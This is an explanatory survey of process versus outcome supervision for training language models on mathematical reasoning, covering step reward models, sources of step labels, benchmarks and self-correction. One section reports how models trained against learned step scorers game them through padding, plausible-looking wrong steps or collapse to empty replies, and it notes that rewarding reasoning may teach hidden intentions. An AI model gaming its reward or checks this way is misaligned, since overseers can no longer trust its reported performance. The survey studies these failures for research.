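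Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, argued for supervising reasoning processes in an April 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument using long-range forecasts. The quality of a forecast depends on its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. A model trained only to get good ratings may produce forecasts that look systematic but are worse in ways that are hard to measure.

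In Ought's method, a developer splits a task into separate calls to a language model, inspects the result of each call and repairs the ones that fail, rather than rewarding the model for its steps. For example, a program that identifies the placebo used in a medical trial first finds the relevant passage and then extracts the answer from it. Reppert and colleagues raised accuracy on this task from 25% to 65% on papers held out for testing, and raised accuracy on questions about language-processing research from 38% to 69%.

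The comparison was with simpler programs, so it shows that breaking up the tasks helped, but not that process supervision beats training on outcomes. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome training to easily outperform process supervision unless developers built much better tools for supervising processes.

### Fewer step errors, similar answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school math problems in GSM8K. For process-based supervision, they started with supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, since these demonstrate every step. The outcome-based alternative used STaR's method, which trains the model on its own attempts that end in the right answer.

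In each test, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then chose one by majority vote on the answers or with a *reward model*, a model trained to score solutions. Some reward models learned from final answers and others from human labels on the steps. To measure errors in the steps, people checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for each model tested.

| Training | How one solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a step error (%) |
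|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer attempts | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own right-answer attempts | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then RL with answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
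| Human solutions, then RL with step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The paper's main result is that step errors among solutions with correct final answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% is for a different model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had only worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% was achieved by applying a reward model trained on final answers to a model that had first learned from human solutions. The drop is therefore not a comparison of outcome and process supervision.

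The first four rows give better evidence. When the method of choosing a solution stayed the same, training on human solutions had little effect on the share of wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind right ones. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

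The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the two kinds of reward model. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200. The step-trained reward model also started from the parameters of the answer-trained one. It then learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, while the answer-trained model used 96 samples for each training problem.

Answer labels can produce sound reasoning steps if they are used to train a reward model, which then trains the main model. When Uesato and colleagues used an answer-trained reward model for reinforcement learning, with no human solutions except five examples in a prompt, step errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. This fits their finding that the reward model had mostly learned to judge steps.

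### A better judge of finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used far more step labels and a harder test. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers trained GPT-4 on these labels to make a *process reward model*, which scores single steps. They trained a second reward model on final answers alone.

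*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared ways of choosing among 1,860 solutions that a fixed model had written for each of 500 test problems. The step-trained selector chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained selector and 69.6% for a majority vote.

The two reward models were trained on different data, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole difference in their results. The answer-trained model had 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the process reward model. The solutions with step labels were mostly ones with wrong answers that an earlier version of the process reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues estimate from smaller experiments that choosing solutions this way makes step labels 2.6 times as efficient.

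They therefore ran a like-for-like comparison with smaller models. All the reward models learned from the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

- a label for each step, from the large process reward model;
- one label for the whole solution, from the same model;
- one label based on a check of the final answer.

Step labels produced the best selectors at every size of training set. The researchers used them only up to the first mistake, so their only advantage over whole-solution labels was showing where the mistake was. Labels based on final answers did worst, partly because they accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. This is good evidence that locating errors helps to train a selector. However, the step labels came from a model rather than people. The test also measured final answers, so it doesn't show whether the chosen solutions had fewer faulty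 steps.

The advantage held on recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in training. Across questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, the step-trained selector got 72.9% right and the answer-trained one 63.8%. (The text gives the number of questions as 224, but the table's four groups add up to 234.)

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step labelling explains why they found a clear difference in answers and Uesato and colleagues didn't. In Lightman's results, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and it did better as the number of labels grew.

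They also describe their result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. That claim goes beyond the experiment, which did not measure safety and trained reward models without using them to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the same question about fields such as medicine and law, where errors are harder to identify.

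### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them for three reasons, according to its 2025 report on R1. First, it is hard to define a single step outside well-structured mathematics. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to raise its score without reasoning better, so the scorer needs retraining, which takes more resources and complicates the process.

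DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. That is consistent with the results of Lightman and colleagues, who tested only ranking. DeepSeek objected to using the models in large-scale reinforcement learning, where it judged the benefit too small for the extra computation. R1 learned to reason well without step rewards, but the report includes no matched comparison to show whether step rewards would have done worse.

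*VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on learned scorers as the main reward, since a model in training can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead uses a program to check each step against rules for what that type of step may take in and produce. This requires neither step labels nor a second model's judgement, but a step can pass the check and still be a bad idea.

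### A theorem about learning from totals

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, giving a single reward at the end makes learning harder by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Under those conditions, their result counters one argument for process supervision, that a single final reward makes learning fundamentally harder.

Their proof recovers step rewards from totals. If steps A and B together earn 1 point, and steps A and C together earn 2, then C is worth one point more than B. With enough overlapping attempts, a learner can estimate a reward for every step and then use any method designed for process supervision. The error in the estimate is bounded, up to a constant, by

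$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a model $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is its average under the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts in the data, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given situation and how often the attempts in the data do.

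In words, the theorem assumes that:

- the attempts come from a fixed dataset, collected before learning starts;
- every step the new model might take appears often enough in the data;
- the true step rewards belong to a known set of candidates;
- the outcome is the sum of the step rewards.

The polynomial factor can still be large. To keep the bound the same, a learner needs data in proportion to $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data. The bound describes the worst case, so a learner may need much less in practice.

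Coverage is a bigger problem for language models. The "situation" in which a model writes its next token is all the text so far, so two attempts share a situation only while they match word for word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a preference-training method, that covering every step then amounts to covering every whole attempt. $C$ can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, which the theorem avoids in other settings. For example, if a new model is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 steps, it is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times as likely to write the whole attempt, so $C$ is at least 117.

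The theorem also doesn't settle whether process supervision rewards better methods, because it concerns only how efficiently a model learns to earn a given total reward. A reward for a right or wrong answer can satisfy the last assumption if all of it is assigned to the final step, even when earlier steps are wrong. For example, a solution with two errors that cancel still earns a total of 1.

It understates the case for outcome supervision in one respect, because it counts attempts but not the cost of labelling them. Having a program check a million final answers costs far less than paying people to check the steps behind them.

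### A small-model comparison in 2026

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues published a comparison that did use both kinds of reward to train the model writing the solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards combined the two:

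$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. For four of the models, they also examined the reasoning on 45 problems. They counted reasoning as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid steps or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid chains (%) | Average deviation from reference length (steps) |
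|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 | 56 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.64 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.49 |

Training with process rewards alone gave the most correct answers but the worst reasoning. The paper's abstract says that process rewards made the steps more valid and kept chains closer to the reference length, but its table shows the opposite. About 10 of the 45 chains were valid after process-only training, compared with 18 after outcome-only training and 27 with the 90% process mixture. The process-only model repeated steps and contradicted itself. Its reward counted each matching calculation, whether or not the calculations formed a coherent argument.

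Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once and warn that the ten-point accuracy gap is only indicative. The process reward was also based on more information, since it used the reference solutions while the outcome reward used only their answers. The result therefore supports giving detailed feedback to a small model on easy problems, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

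The 10% mixture did worse than outcome rewards alone, which the researchers attributed to conflicting signals. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, because it cancels the 10% weight in groups where every answer is wrong. Suppose one of five wrong attempts gets half its steps right and the others get none. Their mixed rewards are 0.05, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +2 for the first and −0.5 for the rest. GRPO therefore reinforces the partly correct attempt as strongly as it would the only right answer in a group. With only one run for each mixture, the difference could also be due to chance.

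### When the reasoning is the result

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback when it doesn't. Proofs clearly lack such a measure, because the question usually states what the model must prove, which makes checking the last line worthless. Lightman and colleagues point out that when there is no easily checked answer, judging whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake.

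DeepSeek applied this idea on a large scale in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The company trained a model to grade proofs for completeness and rigour, and used the grades as a reward for training a model to write proofs. With a lot of test-time computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students.

Reinforcement learning from judgements of reasoning can therefore work in a strong model, despite the difficulties DeepSeek reported with R1. But the grader gave each proof one overall mark instead of scoring each step. A single mark avoids the need to define a step, but it doesn't identify which line was wrong during training.

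## Where judgements of single steps come from and how they fail

DeepSeekMath-V2's grader gave each proof one mark. A process reward model has to judge every step, so it needs examples of steps that have already been judged. The results of process supervision depend on these labels, whether or not it beats outcome supervision. Some developers pay people to write them and others use none, and a high score means something different in each case.

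### Labels from people

PRM800K contains the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues used. Labellers read each solution from the top and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, according to whether they thought it was right given the steps before it. They stopped at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that "correct" becomes ambiguous for a step that builds on a mistake.

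A scorer trained on such labels gives each step $t$ a probability $r_t$ of being correct. The probability that the first error comes at step $j$ is then

$$P(j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

If three steps get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the first error is at step one with probability 0.10, at step two with probability 0.18, and at step three with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. The solution has no error with probability 0.22. Training raises the probability of the position the labeller marked.

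Stopping at the first error leaves a gap. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it, whereas PRM800K has no labels for the correction. Their scorer, RSP, predicts two numbers for each step: the chance $\alpha_t$ that it breaks a sound solution and the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is

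$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose a solution to 29 + 57 is sound with probability 0.95, and the model then writes 9 + 7 = 15. With $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0, the probability drops to about 0.10. If the next line corrects the sum to 16, with $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\beta$ = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.81. Modelling such repairs helps a little. With $\beta$ fixed at zero, Gan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 0.8 points when choosing among finished solutions and by 3.3 points in a search that used the scores to drop unpromising partial solutions.

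### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the labellers with sampling. The method cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. A program then compares the final answers with the known one. The step's score is the fraction of continuations that end in the right answer, so 6 out of 8 gives 0.75. A cruder version marks the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

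This share estimates $q_h$, the chance of reaching the right answer after step $h$, so it measures the step's usefulness rather than its correctness. Suppose the model has written 9 + 7 = 15, but in 6 of 8 continuations it recalculates, gets 16 and ends with 86. The wrong step then also scores 0.75. The cruder rule can label a wrong step "correct" even when the model rarely recovers from it. If each continuation has only a 10% chance of repairing the mistake, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will succeed and the step will get that label.

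Correct steps can also get low scores. If a weak model usually forgets the carry, the correct line "9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1" might lead to 86 only once in eight attempts and score 0.125. So the label depends on which model writes the continuations, and a model that is better at catching mistakes gives wrong steps higher scores. The estimates are also noisy, with a standard error of 0.15 for eight continuations and a true chance of 0.75. Even with only eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

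A step can be wrong even if a right answer can follow it. Alibaba's Qwen team drew attention to this problem in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites for this point. To address it, the Qwen team filtered the data, keeping only labels on which the continuations and a judging model agreed.

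### Labels from a judging model

A judging model reads a solution and marks the steps it thinks are wrong. The developer has to write a prompt and pay for the computation, but doesn't need a known answer. These labels come closer to measuring correctness than continuation scores do, since the judge can reject a mistake that later text repairs. But a scorer trained on them also learns to miss the errors the judge misses. Keeping only the labels that agree with the continuation scores doesn't catch such an error when the continuations recover from it and reach the right answer.

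### Labels from final answers alone

The implicit rewards in PRIME, a method introduced by Cui, Yuan and colleagues in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), need only solutions marked right or wrong. The scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and each token's reward comes from comparing its probability with the one that a fixed reference model gives:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

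The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the rewards. Training makes their sum high for solutions with right answers and low for solutions with wrong ones. A token to which the scorer gives probability 0.6 and the reference model gives 0.3 gets a reward of +0.69$\beta$, and a token with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 gets −1.39$\beta$. The reward measures how much more typical a token is of successful solutions than of the reference model's ordinary text.

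The labels determine only the total, though, so a total of 2 could come from twenty equally good tokens or from a single one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the approach for leaving it unclear which step deserves the credit.

Fan and colleagues use final answers differently in their method, TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each of the solution's steps and gives a verdict on the answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote, including step labels that nobody has checked. The method works to the extent that finding the bad step helps the model get the verdict right.

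Fan and colleagues put a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the solution is right, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it writes anything. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $P_e$ is the share of wrong verdicts. Suppose the verdict is uncertain by 0.9 bits before writing, 10% of verdicts are wrong (which subtracts 0.47 bits), and knowing every step label would still leave the verdict uncertain by 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then hold at least 0.33 bits about the steps. If the model can guess the verdict before writing, the first term, which measures that initial uncertainty, is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound covers only the information in the reasoning, so it doesn't prove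 that the step labels written afterwards are accurate.

### No labels at all

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a scorer, uPRM, without step labels or known answers. Their method uses the probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to marks of approval:

1. Take a solution and propose a position for its first error. Write a plus after every earlier step and a minus after that one.
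2. Read off the probability that the language model gives each mark, and put these probabilities into the formula for $P(j)$. The logarithm of the result is the score of the proposed position.
3. Score about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a modified copy of the same model to propose positions that score well.

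Step 3 had a loophole when every solution in the batch carried the same verdict, such as "no error". The language model predicted that the pattern would continue, so it gave the verdicts a high score whatever the solutions contained. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch have their first error at step one or no error.

The label measures how plausible the language model already rates a step. Training can make those judgements more consistent, but nothing outside the model corrects its consistent mistakes.

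### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests step scorers directly. It contains solutions that various language models wrote to problems from four mathematics collections, and the scorer must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The main measure, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with an error ($a_e$) and on solutions without one ($a_c$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

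A scorer that always reports "no error" gets 0% on faulty solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 is 0. On Omni-MATH, one of the two hardest collections, uPRM found the first error in 34% of faulty solutions and correctly reported no error in 48% of sound ones, for an F1 of 40%.

The table gives results that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, plus those that Gadetsky and colleagues reported for uPRM.

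| Scorer | Source of its training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1, from the PRIME project | Final answers | 54.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| uPRM | None | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as judge | No training as a scorer | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
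| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Final answers | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a judging model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct as judge | No training as a scorer | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini as judge | No training as a scorer | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math-7B rows support the Qwen team's criticism of continuation labels. The two scorers perform similarly on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH the one trained on continuation labels nearly always fails. The scorers were trained on different solutions as well as different labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

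TIPS scored 77.7 after training on only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong. An implicit scorer like PRIME's, trained from the same Qwen3 model on the same solutions, scored 26.7, rising to 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. The difference seems to come from writing out reasoning before judging. When Fan and colleagues had the Qwen3 model output labels without reasoning, it started at 47.5 instead of 63.8, and one pass of training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Chain of thought therefore helps a model judge reasoning as well as produce it.

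The method has the weakness that the bound suggests. As training continued, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at the verdict, but its F1 peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. Gains were also smaller on tasks for AI agents, between 2.5 and 5.4 points in first-error accuracy, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving something out even if no single step is wrong.

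### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest use of step scores is to pick the best of several finished solutions. This requires one number per solution, such as the last step's score, the lowest score or the product of all the scores. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten scorers on sets of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A perfect selector would have been right on 69.1% of problems, while the ten scorers were right on 60.0% to 60.8%.

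The ability to find errors made little difference here. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a scorer trained on continuation labels, averages only 26.6 on ProcessBench but reached 60.0% as a selector, level with a scorer that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. A selector only has to score the right solution above the wrong ones, which it can do without locating their errors.

A judge that reasons can still do better. In Fan and colleagues' test with eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a majority vote got 67.8%, a scorer trained on continuation labels got 69.2% and the thinking version of TIPS got 73.3%, out of a possible 78.1%. The same thinking model got 72.8% before TIPS training, so it had nearly all of its advantage before that training.

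### Preference pairs

Step judgements can also supply pairs for preference training. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a question $x$ with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

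where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred output ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with $\beta$ = 0.1.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it would fall to the same 0.49 if the preferred output became ten times *less* likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred solution likely. The method samples several solutions to each question, pairs those that reach the right answer with those that don't, trains on the pairs and repeats the process with the improved model.

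These pairs need no step labels, but they don't show where the mistake is. If the two solutions start with exactly the same words, the shared part cancels out of the loss. Beyond the shared part, as with any outcome reward, training also penalises the sound steps of the rejected solution, and it can favour a lucky guess.

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) pair single steps instead. They find the first wrong step in a solution, keep the correct steps before it as part of the question, and pair the wrong step with a better one. For 29 + 57, the shared part might be "9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1", the preferred step "2 + 5 + 1 = 8" and the rejected step "2 + 5 = 7". The loss then applies only where the solution went wrong, but the method depends on a person or model locating the error correctly. The better step comes from a new continuation that reached the right answer, so it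 can have the same flaw as a Math-Shepherd label.

In *Recycling Failures*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also cut a failed attempt at its first bad step, which they define as the first with a score of 0.5 or less. They have DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the rest, then they return the repaired attempt to the GRPO group instead of making a pair. They do this only when at least two attempts have failed, so the group still contains a failure for comparison.

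### How a model learns to please the scorer

As DeepSeek reported for R1, step scores are riskier as a reward in reinforcement learning than for ranking finished solutions, because training makes text that exploits the scorer's errors more common. Rewarding the reasoning text may also teach a model to hide its intentions, but the failures below don't depend on the model having intentions.

Step scorers can fail by rewarding padding. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two existing kinds of step scorer as the only reward. The reward rose quickly while accuracy on mathematics tests fell. The model's answers grew very long and repetitive, scoring close to 1 on a measure of repetition that runs from 0 to 1.

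A model can also learn to write steps that merely look right. *VeriGate* trained a model on the product of its step scores. When asked for a ratio in a figure of nested circles and squares, the model wrote numbered steps and tidy formulas and earned a high score, but its answer was wrong. On a set of hard problems, the scorer used in training gave this model an average of 0.51, while a different scorer gave it 0.03. A model trained with the paper's own method got 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so the first model's higher training score did not come with more correct answers.

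Gadetsky and colleagues saw responses become too short, the opposite of padding. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels, the model replied with little more than blank lines after about 30 updates. With uPRM as the scorer, the collapse came at around 100 updates and was milder, with the model writing one sensible step and then stopping.

The best trick depends on how training combines the scores:

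| Attempt | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps scoring 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Twenty padded steps scoring 0.5 each | 10 | 0.5 |
| One step scoring 0.95, then nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A sum favours padding. The lowest score removes that incentive, but a model that stops early has fewer chances to write a bad step.

### Scoring by the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) introduced PURE, which uses approximately the lowest step score as the reward. Cheng and colleagues found that this delays exploitation of the reward, but they believe exploitation is inevitable if step scores are the only reward. They therefore recommend also checking the final answer on 10% of problems.

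Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE in their experiments, including the two described above that collapsed, so scoring by the weakest step is not enough to prevent collapse. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed within 50 updates when the scorer had learned from human labels, but lasted all 532 with uPRM and showed no sign of exploitation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, uPRM alone raised average accuracy on three tests to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for a reward based on final answers. The researchers don't know why uPRM, which is trained without labels, is harder to exploit.

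Zhang and colleagues instead changed the scorer. Theirs, called CRM, estimates for each step the chance $h_t$ that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong there, given that it was sound until then. The reward is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. The rewards sum to the log of the estimated chance that the final answer is right. Training with CRM produced no surge in repetition. Average accuracy on six tests was 48.5%, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 43.7% for a reward based on final answers. Much of that lead comes from AIME24, where the model trained with CRM solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 8 for PURE and 9 for the answer-based reward.

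### Letting the final answer overrule the scorer

*VeriGate* (May 2026) uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the final answers provide a training signal, so the method is ordinary GRPO. The step scorer also stays off when every attempt succeeds.

When the scorer is on, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones in the attempt:

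$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k} \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. A step therefore gets credit for what it leads to. If the model finds a style that raises every sum in the group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same factor, the advantages don't change, so the style isn't rewarded.

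That protection doesn't cover padding, which changes the sums unevenly. In an attempt with twenty steps that each score 0.5, the first step has a sum of 10, while in an attempt with five steps that each score 0.9, it has a sum of only 4.5. The first step of a long, mediocre attempt can therefore get more credit than the first step of a short, good one.

The gate does most of the work, as the averages over six tests for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct suggest:

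| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO, a variant) | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Without a gate, both ways of using step scores did worse than ignoring them. With the gate, VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model and 1.6 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter model. The "about 20%" and "12%" in the abstract are relative gains. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one test, AMC, and Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, achieved more than half of the improvement.

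The gate also makes training depend on the scorer for the hardest problems, where scorers are least reliable. On DAPO-MATH, a difficult training set, the smaller model failed every attempt at 83% of problems before training and at 78% after one pass of GRPO. In the same paper, step scores match correctness fairly well on an easier set of competition problems but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores.

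Gan and colleagues tested a version of the gate that uses each step's own score without adding the scores of later steps. GRPO alone averaged 63.0% on six tests. Adding the Qwen team's scorer raised the average to 63.3%, adding a scorer trained on human labels lowered it to 59.0%, and adding RSP raised it to 65.4%. All of RSP's advantage over GRPO comes from AIME, where it scored 38.9% against GRPO's 23.3%. Its average on the other five tests was very slightly lower than GRPO's.

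## Training a model to check and correct its own work

A step scorer judges a solution from outside. The model that wrote the solution can also review it, which researchers call *reflection*. Suppose a model adds 29 and 57 and gets 76. A full correction has three parts:

- noticing that something is wrong (57 + 30 is 87, so 76 is too low);
- locating the error (the carried 1 is missing from the tens);
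- repairing it (2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86).

A model can do one part without the others. It may notice that 76 is too low and then change the wrong digit, or it may start again and get 86 without finding the mistake.

Outside information can help a model find its mistakes. A failed test shows that there is an error, and an error message that names a line of code helps locate it. Without such help, the model has to correct itself using only its own text and knowledge, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call *intrinsic self-correction* in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. It matters a great deal in practice, because people mostly ask models questions they don't already know the answers to.

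### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

A model that reviews all its answers also reviews the right ones, and may change them. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. If the review repairs 8 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones, 63 are right afterwards, a net gain of 3 points. In general,

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before the review, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs (here 8 of 40, or 20%), and $s$ is the share of right answers that it spoils (5 of 60, or 8.3%).

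With the same two rates, a model that starts with 90 right answers would repair 2 and spoil 7.5, for a net loss of 5.5 points. Review breaks even at an accuracy of about 71%, so the more accurate a model already is, the more careful its review has to be. With a reliable test, the model can leave its right answers alone. In the earlier example, it would keep all 60, and the same 8 repairs would bring the total to 68.

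### Reflexion: written lessons between attempts

Early enthusiasm for reflection came largely from experiments that gave the model outside information. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model attempted a task, received a verdict on the attempt, and wrote itself a short lesson if it had failed. The prompt for the next attempt included the last one to three lessons, while the model's parameters stayed the same.

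In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. It then wrote down that it should go to desk 1 first, where the lamp was, and succeeded on the second attempt. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while an agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

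For programming, the model wrote and ran its own tests. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar collection, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the tests were less reliable. Of the MBPP programs that passed them, 16% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also separated the tests from the lessons, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

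| Tests | Written lessons | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |

Eight points is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence on its own. But a plausible explanation for the second row is that, without tests, the model couldn't tell whether a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some working ones.

### What happened without the right answers

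On question answering, Reflexion checked each answer against the correct one. Huang and colleagues pointed out that this also ends revision once an answer is correct, so the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one. They compared review with and without access to the correct answers, allowing up to two rounds.

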